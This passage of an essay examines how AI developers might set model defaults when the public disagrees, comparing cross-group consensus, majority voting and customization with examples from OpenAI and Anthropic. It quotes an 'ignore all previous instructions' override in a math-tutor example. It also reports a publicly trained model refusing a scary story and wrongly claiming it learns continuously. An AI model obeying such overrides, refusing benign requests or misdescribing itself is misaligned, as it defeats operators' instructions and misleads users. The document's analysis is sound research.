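# Personalization or shared defaults: what to do when the public cannot agree on how AI should behave

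## The choice when the public cannot agree on a rule

When users want different things from an AI model, its developer can personalize the model's behavior or set a shared default. Personalization varies the behavior from one user to the next, based on what each user chooses or what the system infers. A shared default is the behavior every user gets unless they ask for another. The question became practical in 2023, when AI developers began asking members of the public what rules their models should follow. Some proposed rules won wide support, but others left people divided even after discussion. Where people remain divided, a developer still has to decide how its model will behave.

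### What determines a model's behavior

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text in reply to a person's messages. They learn from a broad range of data, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explains, rather than being programmed line by line. OpenAI's staff then shape its models' behavior with further training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. OpenAI intended its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, partly as guidelines for these raters. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, which it also uses in training.

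A written rule of this kind is a target, and models do not always meet it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons. Training may lag behind revisions to the text or teach something nobody intended. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gave the right answers in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons and behave wrongly in new situations. So when members of the public persuade a developer to adopt a rule, the model's behavior changes only as far as the training works.

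After training, two more parties can influence how the model behaves. The company that builds a product on it, which OpenAI calls the developer and Anthropic calls the operator, can give it standing instructions that the user often cannot see. The user can then make requests in the conversation. In Anthropic's example, an airline instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. In OpenAI's example, a developer instructs an AI math tutor to give only hints. If a student tells the tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions take priority over the student's.

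OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Root rules are at the top, and no message can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set or vary them, for instance according to a user's age. The developer's instructions are third, the user's are fourth, and guidelines are last. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate sets aside the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. A rule's level therefore matters as much as its wording, because the level determines who may change it. Anthropic describes a similar layering, in which operators adjust Claude's behavior within Anthropic's bounds and users adjust it within the operator's. Operators cannot override a few protections for users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell people what it cannot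 help them with, so that they can look elsewhere.

### Defaults and limits

A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the company deploying it has asked for anything different. Anthropic similarly defines default behavior as how Claude behaves "absent other instructions". A limit is a rule that no user setting can change.

Developers cannot avoid having defaults. If someone asks for code without saying whether they want an explanation, the model must still either include one or leave it out. OpenAI acknowledges that a model could in theory work out many such answers from higher principles, but considers this impractical and hard on users, who could not predict the result. It prefers to write the defaults down and let people change them. Style can shift with context, as in the pirate case, but OpenAI wants defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity to change only on explicit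 instruction, so that whoever changes them knows they have done so.

Many settings are uncontroversial. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a personalization menu in ChatGPT where users can pick a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. Hardly anyone minds how many emoji a stranger's assistant uses. People have stronger opinions about how an assistant should answer moral questions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made reserve the default. OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes three cases. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the strongest evidence. On matters of taste, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally present laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives "without taking a stance", though it should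 clearly call genocide and slavery wrong. The release notes for the later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to this default. Anthropic wants Claude to show professional reticence on hot-button political issues. Claude may set out the arguments about abortion, for example, but by default it should not volunteer an opinion.

Developers can override these defaults. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the correct reply is a plain no with reasons. The user may not know about the developer's instruction.

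### Asking the public

A public-input experiment is a study in which a developer or research group asks ordinary people what rules an AI model should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for proposals published on May 25, started a round of these experiments by offering ten grants of $100,000. Each winning team was to design a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides by a transparent method, then test it with at least 500 people and publish a report by October 20. The call included sample questions. Should an AI by default reflect the persona of a median individual in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group, or something else? How far should an AI be personalized to a user's tastes, and within what boundaries? When someone asks about the views of public figures, should an assistant stay neutral,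 refuse, or provide sources? Should its answers on women's rights or LGBTQ rights change with the location or culture in which people use it? OpenAI did not bind itself to the results, and wrote that the specific answers mattered less than progress in the methods. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One of the ten winners, Inclusive.AI, compared ways of voting. In the same year, Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from the public in its Collective Constitutional AI project.

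The median person in the world and the median person in one country may want different things, so whoever picks the population has already decided much of the outcome. The median is also a better guide when preferences lie along a scale, such as how formal an assistant should be, because it may be a point most people can accept. When the assistant must either follow a rule or not, the median individual holds the majority's view, and choosing that view concedes nothing to the minority.

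### Which disagreements persist

Some splits in a vote come from the wording. One person may reject the statement that an assistant should share its moral views because she pictures unprompted sermons, while another accepts it because he pictures a direct answer to a question. If the statement included the words "when asked", the two might agree. OpenAI's 2023 call made this a test of good deliberation, which should bring out arguments based on people's values rather than on "superficial misunderstandings". It counted as success either a higher level of consensus or a deeper understanding of opposing views, though people who reach only that understanding still disagree.

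OpenAI says the staff who write its Model Spec were pleasantly surprised to find that real consensus is often possible once they describe the tradeoffs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. That is encouraging, but these staff are colleagues at one company, who presumably start out closer in their views than strangers do. Precise wording can also expose disagreements that a vague rule hides. Almost everyone can accept the rule "be helpful and safe", for example, because it leaves open which content a model should refuse.

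OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarizes ten grant projects that give some evidence about the public's views. One team, Collective Dialogues, asked Americans to work out guidelines for an assistant on several topics, including vaccine information, which divides the country. Every resulting guideline had more than 72% support within each of three groups: Democrats, Republicans and independents. Because the team designed its process to search for such proposals, the figure is evidence that agreement can exist on a divisive topic, but not that it exists on every one. In each session, the team also found a small group who felt strongly that restricting an assistant from answering certain questions was wrong no matter what. More information or redrafting would probably not win these people over unless the restriction was dropped.

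Many of the teams also saw opinions change often, even from one day to the next, which complicates both earlier findings. A split or an agreement that shows up in a single session may be gone in a week. OpenAI concluded that a process should dig deep enough to reach values that are hard to change, and be sensitive enough, or recur often enough, to catch real shifts of view. For the same reason, it takes more than one vote to establish an irreconcilable disagreement, which here means a split over a rule that remains after people have heard the reasons and looked for a compromise. A disagreement that meets this definition may still be resolved later.

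Disagreements also differ in whether they concern facts or values. Researchers can test whether hearing an assistant's moral verdict shifts people's own opinions, but whether such a shift would be bad is a question of value. Two people might read the same experiment and agree that the effect is real, yet one might want the assistant to keep quiet because people should form their moral views for themselves, while the other might see the shift as simply the effect of good advice. Neither more evidence nor a more intelligent model will settle that disagreement. As OpenAI writes in explaining why capable models still need written rules, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

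Evidence does not always settle factual disputes. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user insists that the Earth is flat even after the assistant has told him what scientists think, and the ideal reply lets him keep his belief. Disputes over values, meanwhile, are not always irreconcilable, because people with opposed values sometimes accept the same rule for different reasons, or accept a narrower version of it.

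A disagreement over a moral question is different from a disagreement over what the assistant should do when someone raises it, and a developer has to resolve only the second. Two people on opposite sides of the euthanasia debate may both want the assistant to stay out of it, each fearing that it would take the other's side. Two people who think euthanasia should be legal may disagree about whether the assistant should say so. The vaccine guidelines are like the first case, since people who were far apart on vaccines could agree on how an assistant should talk about them.

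### The options

Where bad wording caused the split, the developer can rewrite the rule, and where people are mistaken about the facts it can show them the evidence and ask again. For a split that survives both, there are five main ways of responding:

- The developer keeps only the rules that have cross-group agreement, meaning support within each opinion group and not only in the total count, and drops the rest.
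- It lets the majority decide and gives everyone the rule that more people prefer.
- It has the model abstain, that is, withhold its own verdict on the contested question, by refusing, by staying silent on its view or by laying out the main views.
- It leaves the matter to customization, so that each user deliberately chooses the behavior through settings or instructions, within limits.
- It provides community models, where a nation, faith, language group or other community gets a separate model or a separate set of defaults.

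A developer can combine these options. Customization in particular needs to be paired with another, because many people will never open the settings and the model still has to behave in some way for them.

### An invented population

An invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, will help compare the options. A developer consults 1,000 users of its assistant. They fall into two opinion groups, which are sets of people who tend to answer alike across many proposed rules. Group A has 600 people and group B has 400.

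Under Rule R, the assistant should give its own verdict on contested moral questions when asked. Contested questions include whether euthanasia should be legal, but not whether genocide is wrong. Under the opposite rule, the assistant should withhold its verdict even when asked, which is close to the default that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen.

| Group | People | Support rule R | Want the opposite rule |
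|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| B | 400 | 80 | 320 |

Neither group is unanimous, so a person's group often, but not always, predicts their view of rule R. Assume also that the disagreement is irreconcilable in the sense above. All 1,000 people have heard the reasons, understand the rule in the same way, and agree on the relevant facts, but they have tried and failed to find a compromise. The counts record which side each person takes, but not how strongly anyone feels or whether a person who wants a verdict from her own assistant also wants her neighbor's assistant to give one.

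## Keeping only the rules that opposed groups accept

A developer that keeps only the rules that opposed groups accept does not have to take sides, because a rule that one side rejects is left out of the shared default. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried versions of this. Anthropic's experiment shows more about the consequences, because the company trained a model on the resulting rules and tested its behavior.

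### How Anthropic collected rules from the public

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter drew spam and off-topic statements. They expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't read about it or discuss it, so the sample probably leaned toward people unusually interested in AI.

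Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people respond to short statements with "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and can submit their own. Anthropic required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but the totals give 34 per statement.) Participants did not talk to one another, and Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might have produced more considered views. Discussion or better wording might therefore have resolved some of the splits in these votes.

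The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that a written principle could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. The team had also supplied 21 seed statements to show the first participants what a usable rule looked like, seven of them from the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude.

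### Opinion groups and the cross-group score

Polis forms opinion groups from votes alone, so a group need not correspond to a party or a religion. It starts with a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, according to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026). Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then reduces each row to a point on a flat map, where people who voted alike lie close together. Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the points into groups, and Anthropic's participants fell into two of them.

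Polis also gives each statement a score for cross-group agreement, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, defined. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement, and it multiplies these estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project, in *Group Informed Consensus*, recommends adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes, so that the estimate starts at one half when nobody has voted yet:

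score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Huang and colleagues write the score as a plain product of probabilities, without the added 1 and 2, which hardly matter once a group has cast hundreds of votes.

In the invented population, 480 of the 600 people in group A and 80 of the 400 in group B support rule R. Under a third rule, the assistant lays out the main arguments on each side of a contested moral question. In the same population, 450 people in group A (75%) and 280 in group B (70%) support this rule.

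| Rule | Group A | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: give a verdict when asked | 481/602 ≈ 0.80 | 81/402 ≈ 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Opposite of R: withhold the verdict | 121/602 ≈ 0.20 | 321/402 ≈ 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Lay out both sides | 451/602 ≈ 0.75 | 281/402 ≈ 0.70 | 0.52 |

The third rule scores far higher, but it is not a compromise on the original dispute, because an assistant that lays out both sides can still either give a verdict or withhold one.

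Because the estimates are multiplied, strong support in one group cannot make up for a lack of support in another. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, and it lets even a small group block a rule. If a third group of 50 people joined the invented population and only 10 of them supported laying out both sides, the rule's score would drop from 0.52 to 0.11, although 70% of all participants would still support it. Remesh, another deliberation platform, uses the lowest group's approval instead of the product. Without the added group, rule R and its opposite each score 0.20 on that measure, and the third rule scores 0.70.

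Both scores depend on how people are grouped. Blair and colleagues tested the Polis method on 2007 French presidential election data in which voters marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval, drawn from across the political range, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates because of the groups it had found. Blair and colleagues propose checking many divisions instead of one. Each statement divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and another statement scores well if it has support on both sides of many such divisions. Two measures of this kind ranked Bayrou first.

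They also found that rankings from the Polis method became noticeably less reliable when they hid more than half of the votes. Anthropic's participants cast at most about 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements, but that still gave Polis about 38 votes to place each participant. Hiding most of a ballot with 12 or 16 candidates leaves only one or two votes per person. Anthropic's groups were therefore probably more reliable than one would expect from the percentage alone, though different groups could still have changed which rules passed.

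### Which rules passed

To set a cutoff, Anthropic's researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the company's own constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They matched that number mainly because they knew that training worked with a document of about that density and length. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. Merging overlapping statements left 75 principles.

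This threshold was demanding. If two groups support a rule equally, about 85% of each must agree for it to pass. The invented rule about laying out both sides would have failed. A guideline with 72% support in each of three groups, roughly the lowest level the Collective Dialogues team reported for its guidelines, would have scored only 0.37 and also failed. In Anthropic's experiment the median score was 0.70, just under the cutoff, and a statement with that score has at least 70% agreement in both groups. Many excluded statements were therefore popular with both groups, so exclusion alone is weak evidence of a real conflict.

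Few of the statements were divisive. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share of people who agree and the share who disagree. It ranges from 0 for unanimous agreement to 1 for an even split. The median statement scored 0.25. Rule R, with 560 people for it and 440 against, would score 0.88.

The clearest conflict was between two statements that both failed because neither had enough support across the two groups. One put "the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights". The other was "The AI should prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare." The researchers wrote both as seed statements, so the votes show how participants responded to them, not what participants would have raised unprompted.

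Yet participants accepted each value on its own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists all 75 principles, including one that favors responses encouraging "the common good between humans" and another that favors respect for human autonomy. Participants did not agree on which of the two should rank higher. A model needs a ranking only when the two conflict, for instance when a user asks whether a government should make vaccination compulsory, and the list gives it little help then. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between the principles up to the model.

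Other contested subjects are missing too. Of the eight seed statements the researchers had tagged as potentially controversial, only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final list, while those on free speech, marginalized communities, historical injustice and support for democracy have none. The list does include some very general rules, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", the most acceptable response or the most worthwhile one. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how the model should apply it, and a score for agreement on the principle cannot measure that disagreement.

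### How the trained model behaved

The researchers turned each statement into an instruction for choosing between responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a grader model picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to produce responses like the ones picked. The team trained two small models with the same data and settings, one using the public's constitution and one using Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlap, but the public's puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

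The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of language understanding and 85.6% on grade-school math, while the other scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard social bias test, including age, religion and disability, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the improvement as "clear but small". The harmlessness results are harder to interpret because Anthropic reported no significant difference in 2023, whereas Huang and colleagues report a barely significant one and label the score as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another.

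The public's rules did not make the model noticeably worse. It is less clear whether the model followed them, because the team had no direct measure of that and relied partly on comparing answers to individual prompts. When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the comparison model declined to take a view. The first answer fits the public's emphasis on facts.

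Other answers suggest that participants did not foresee the effects of their rules. One principle favors the response that is "least scary", and the public's model refused to tell a scary story. People who voted for that rule were probably thinking of a menacing AI, not a ghost story. Another principle favors responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, while the comparison model said, more accurately, that its responses did not change with new experience. Opposed groups can therefore agree on a rule and both dislike the result. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behavior, which would let them see such results before voting.

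### OpenAI's study of August 2025

OpenAI took this more concrete approach in *Collective alignment* (2025) and asked people to judge particular answers. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, with roughly a third living in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

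On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressions of uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% does not establish cross-group agreement. Everyone might disagree with the Model Spec on a fifth of the cases, or the same fifth of participants might disagree with it on nearly all of them, which would be much more worrying. The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI says this model was previously trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec and may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, choosing at random would produce about 50% agreement.

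OpenAI concentrated on cases where participants agreed with each other but disagreed with the Model Spec. It turned widely shared preferences into proposed changes, some drafted by a researcher and some by a reasoning model. Public agreement was not enough to change the Model Spec, because OpenAI's internal reviewers also had to approve each proposal. They adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that don't show up when one person ranks one answer, such as the risk that a more permissive rule could make mass manipulation easier. OpenAI was also less willing to change rules with higher authority, and it did not check the final proposals with participants.

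Where participants disagreed with one another, OpenAI left the matter for future research. It wrote that some of these disagreements reveal cultural divides and value tradeoffs where "no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Legitimacy and stability

A developer that gives everyone the same default should be able to justify it to everyone, and this is easier if people in each group already accept it. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair and do not need to discover the true moral theory. Under the cross-group score, no member of group B has to live with a rule merely because group A is larger.

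Shared rules are also more likely to last. Suppose group A shrinks to 400 people and group B grows to 600, while opinions within each group stay the same. Support for rule R falls from 560 to 440, so a default based on the total count would reverse. The scores in the table barely change, because they depend on the proportions within each group, not the groups' sizes. A developer that relied on these scores would not have to retrain its model each time its user base changed. But this advantage lasts only while people keep their opinions, and many of OpenAI's grant teams saw opinions change.

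The best-known philosophical defense of this approach comes from John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a society could be both just and stable when free discussion will not reconcile its citizens' religious and moral views. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles of justice for different reasons drawn from their own outlooks. For example, a devout believer may support freedom of religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he thinks the state should not judge beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because it cannot win. If the balance of power changes, the stronger side has a reason to abandon the truce, but people in an overlapping consensus still have their own reasons to support the principles.

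Votes on Polis cannot distinguish principled support for a rule from strategic support. Of the 450 people in group A who voted "agree" on having the assistant lay out both sides, some may believe that people should work out moral questions for themselves. Others may only fear that the assistant would argue against them, and would drop the rule if they learned that the assistant shared their opinions. A developer could separate these groups by asking whether they would still want the rule if the assistant agreed with them. Only answers to a question like that would justify claiming the kind of stability that Rawls had in mind.

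Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which most people cannot easily leave. Someone who dislikes an assistant's defaults can often switch to another assistant, so the case for requiring defaults that everyone can accept may be weaker. That case becomes stronger if a few models dominate the market or if people have to use a particular one at work or school.

### What the model does without a rule

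The main objection is that a model still has to do something when the developer leaves out a rule. When a user asks for a verdict, the assistant must do either what rule R requires or what its opposite requires, even if the developer drops both rules. Its behavior then depends on the developer's other choices or on what the model learned from its training data. A later section examines who holds that power.

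Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's current defaults, the assistant would generally withhold its opinion. This would satisfy the 440 people who wanted that rule but not the 560 who wanted a verdict, even though both rules failed with nearly the same score.

Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence that a model's political leanings can come from something other than the rules people chose. When the researchers gave both trained models questions from American opinion surveys, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the difference was statistically significant. No principle in the public's constitution calls for this lean, and changing the constitution did not measurably change it. The most likely cause is something the two models shared, such as their training data. The evidence is not conclusive, because the constitutions also shared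 many principles.

Broad principles might fill many of the gaps, but people can accept the same principle and disagree about what it requires. The public's model declined to answer the survey's political questions more often than the other model did, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its principles about impartiality. Perhaps people who cannot agree on politics can at least agree that the assistant should stay out of it. One of the public statements behind those principles says that the AI should "not try to inject its opinion", which could mean that it should not volunteer an opinion or that it should refuse to give one even when asked. People disagree about exactly this in the case of rule R.

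The high threshold also favors whatever the model already does, because a group that opposes a new rule can block it. The existing behavior then continues for everyone, although the public may never have approved it either. Anthropic released its voting data, so anyone can look up which statements failed. To judge the effect of leaving a rule out, people would also need to know how the model behaves without it.

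Lowering the threshold would admit more rules but would not settle the dispute over rule R. The scores of R and its opposite differ only in the fourth decimal place, and only because of the added 1 and 2, so any reasonable threshold that admitted one would admit both. A developer that wants the public to decide between them needs a different method.

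## Deciding by majority vote

A majority vote would make rule R the shared default. Under R, the assistant gives its verdict on contested moral questions when asked. In the invented population, 560 people (56%) support R. The other 440 want the opposite but would get R anyway. Of these, 320 belong to group B, where only one person in five supports R.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for letting the 560 prevail is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. It concerns a choice between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the four conditions that May placed on a voting method:

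- Universal domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote, so if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the method favors neither option, so if everyone changes sides, the result reverses.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people move toward an option, the result never moves away from it, and if the vote was tied, their move breaks the tie.

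May proved that majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other method does. To see why, suppose 1,000 people split 500 to 500. If everyone switches sides, the count is still 500 to 500, so anonymity requires the same result, but neutrality requires the opposite one. Only a tie satisfies both. If one opponent of R then switches sides, making the count 501 to 499, positive responsiveness requires that R win. R also wins if more opponents switch.

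Anyone who prefers another method must therefore give up at least one condition. For fixed groups, the cross-group score violates anonymity. If 100 supporters of R in group A swapped votes with 100 opponents in group B, the total would still be 560, but R's score would rise from 0.16 to 0.28. A cutoff also violates neutrality if the model's existing behavior continues whenever a new rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that favoring one option can be justified, as when a court presumes innocence. A developer could argue that the assistant should likewise withhold verdicts unless a large majority wants them, but supporters of R would dispute that presumption.

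The eighteenth-century French theorist Nicolas de Condorcet gave a different argument, that majorities tend to be right. Suppose there is a correct answer about rule R, and each of 1,001 people independently has a 52% chance of finding it. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if each person's chance is 48%. Nobody can check which figure is closer on a question of values, and people in the same opinion group probably don't reach their views independently. Condorcet's argument is therefore little help with an irreconcilable disagreement.

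### Respect for the people who lose

May's conditions describe a fair method, but someone who loses the vote may still ask why she should accept the result. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives an answer that applies in what he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics* that these are two facts about modern societies: citizens feel the need for a common framework, decision or course of action, and they disagree about what it should be.

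Suppose one of the 440 opponents asks why she should put up with rule R. Its supporters can answer that her vote counted as much as anyone else's, and that giving it more weight would have meant giving someone else's less. They can say this even though she has heard their reasons for the rule and reasonably disagrees. The majority can outvote her without treating her as ignorant or unreasonable. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2002) quotes Waldron, who considers equal votes "a way of respecting persons".

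Eisgruber finds one of Waldron's arguments powerful but rejects another, which holds that disagreement alone obliges a democratic government to be neutral. If Eisgruber is right, a developer does not have to put a rule to a vote merely because some people object to it.

Waldron's argument also depends on people needing a common decision. A country needs one rule about which side of the road to drive on, but an assistant can give verdicts to one user and withhold them from the next. Unless one user's settings affect other people, the 560 can have what they want without imposing it on the 440. A vote might still be a fair way to choose the default for people who never open the settings, but a vote that took the choice away from everyone else would be much harder to justify.

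### Strong feelings

The 560 supporters may have only a mild preference for verdicts, while the 440 opponents may think an assistant that gives verdicts is doing real harm. An ordinary vote doesn't measure this difference. Defenders of majority rule can reply that strong feelings are not evidence of being right, and that people would exaggerate their feelings if they knew the developer was taking intensity into account.

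Quadratic voting discourages people from exaggerating how strongly they feel. Everyone receives the same budget of credits to spend on a set of proposals. Casting n votes on one proposal takes n² credits, so 5 votes take 25 credits and 10 take 100. Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, from 9 for the fifth to 19 for the tenth, so people cast many votes only on the proposals they care about most.

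Suppose each person has 100 credits. The opponents of R spend all of theirs on this rule, and the supporters spend a quarter:

| Side | People | Credits each | Votes each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against R | 440 | 100 | 10 | 4,400 |
| For R | 560 | 25 | 5 | 2,800 |

The minority wins, but its strong feelings count for less than they would at one credit per vote. Because the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes, each opponent spends four times as many credits as a supporter but gets only twice as many votes. At one credit per vote, the opponents would have won by 44,000 to 14,000. The supporters could have prevented the minority's win by spending about 62 credits each, which would have left them fewer for other proposals.

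If rule R were the only proposal, everyone would spend all 100 credits because they would have no reason to save any, and R would win by 5,600 to 4,400, just as in an ordinary vote. A developer would therefore have to put many rules on the ballot, and its choice of the other rules would affect the result for R. If it added several that mattered greatly to R's opponents, they would have fewer credits left to spend against R.

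Fake accounts are another problem. A person gets 10 votes by spending 100 credits from one account, but could get 14 by splitting the credits between two accounts, because 7 votes take only 49 credits. Extra accounts that came with their own budgets would give that person even more votes. Ordinary voting is also vulnerable to fake accounts, so either method requires a developer to check that each voter is a different person.

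One of the projects that OpenAI funded, Inclusive.AI, also measured intensity, by letting participants distribute voting tokens across many statements.

### Groups that keep losing

Suppose groups A and B divide on ten rules the same way they do on rule R. Group A's preferred rule wins 560 to 440 every time. Each vote is fair on its own, but most people in group B never get a rule they want.

Defenders of majority voting usually reply that coalitions shift, so people who lose on one question win on another. That may be less true of opinion groups on Polis, whose members vote alike on many statements. A sharp division into groups is some evidence that the same people will keep ending up on the same side.

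Waldron replies that losing a vote is not in itself an injustice. He distinguishes the people who are outvoted from the people whose rights are at stake. The worrying case is when they are the same people and the decision wrongs them. On abortion, by contrast, many women and many men are on each side. Rule R has a similar pattern, because 120 people in group A lose the vote and 80 in group B win it. The rule also applies in the same way to everyone's questions.

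Majority voting would be harder to defend if group B were a religious minority and the proposed rule let the assistant mock its faith. Waldron accepts that his case for leaving decisions about rights to a majority is weaker when prejudice isolates a minority from potential allies. A developer could protect such a group by setting some limits that no vote can change. It would then have to decide which limits to set, and the groups would probably disagree about that too.

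### Cycles among three or more options

May's theorem covers two options, but an assistant has more than two ways to handle a moral question. It could give a verdict, lay out both sides without one, or decline to discuss the subject. Suppose three people rank these behaviors as follows:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Verdict | Both sides | Decline |
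| Ben | Both sides | Decline | Verdict |
| Cleo | Decline | Verdict | Both sides |

Cleo would like the assistant to avoid the subject, but if it has to address it, she prefers an openly stated opinion to a summary that might hide one.

Ana and Cleo would rather the AI give a verdict than present both sides. Ana and Ben would rather it present both sides than decline. Ben and Cleo would rather it decline than give a verdict. So each behavior loses to another by two votes to one, even though every voter has a consistent ranking. Condorcet discovered this possibility, which social choice theorists call a cycle.

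In a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result, because the option left out of the first vote wins. If the three people first vote between giving a verdict and giving both sides, giving a verdict wins and then loses to declining. If they first vote between giving both sides and declining, the final winner is giving a verdict. If they first vote between declining and giving a verdict, the final winner is giving both sides.

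Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting method that turns individual rankings into a collective one can meet five conditions that seem reasonable. But cycles cannot arise if the options lie on a single scale and everyone likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite. Ana's and Ben's preferences fit this pattern on a scale from saying most to saying least, but Cleo ranks the middle option last.

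A scale of this kind may exist for a single question, such as how formal the assistant should be. One is less likely to exist for a whole document like the Model Spec, where drafts can differ in many ways. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when options vary along several dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and a series of votes can end at almost any option. A developer can avoid this by asking about one rule at a time, but then the result depends more on which questions it asks and how it words them.

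### Who gets to vote

May's theorem also assumes that someone has already decided who votes. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example all live in one country, and the developer then adds 1,000 users from a second country, of whom 300 support R. The count becomes 860 for R and 1,140 against, so R now loses even though nobody has changed their mind.

National elections partly settle the question of who should vote, because the voters are mostly the people who have to live under the laws. A company that sells one model around the world has several possible electorates. It could count its current users, which would give more influence to countries where the product is popular. It could give each country an equal vote, which would make a person in a small country count for more than a person in a large one. Or it could count everyone the model might affect, including people who have never used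 it. The company can't choose among these options by a vote without first deciding who may vote.

A developer can reduce the problem by counting each country separately. If R wins in every country, the choice of electorate hardly matters. If R wins in some countries and loses in others, the developer at least knows that the overall result depends partly on how it weighted the countries.

Developers ask a sample of people instead of holding an election. In a random sample of 1,000, a result of 56% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so R's lead would probably be real. But people recruited online are not a random sample of the world. OpenAI reports that some of its grant teams found such participants more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams also struggled to reach people with little access to technology.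 When the Rappler team held discussions in the Philippines, speech recognition tools transcribed languages such as Tagalog poorly.

### A vote at the end of a search for agreement

The Collective Dialogues project, another of OpenAI's grant winners, combined voting with a search for common ground. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run involved at least 1,500 Americans, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

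A first group of 250 to 300 people learned about the topic, wrote suggestions and voted on one another's. The researchers selected suggestions with high support in every demographic group, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, a second group commented on it, and a third group of 1,000 voted on the result.

| Topic | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
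|---|---|---|
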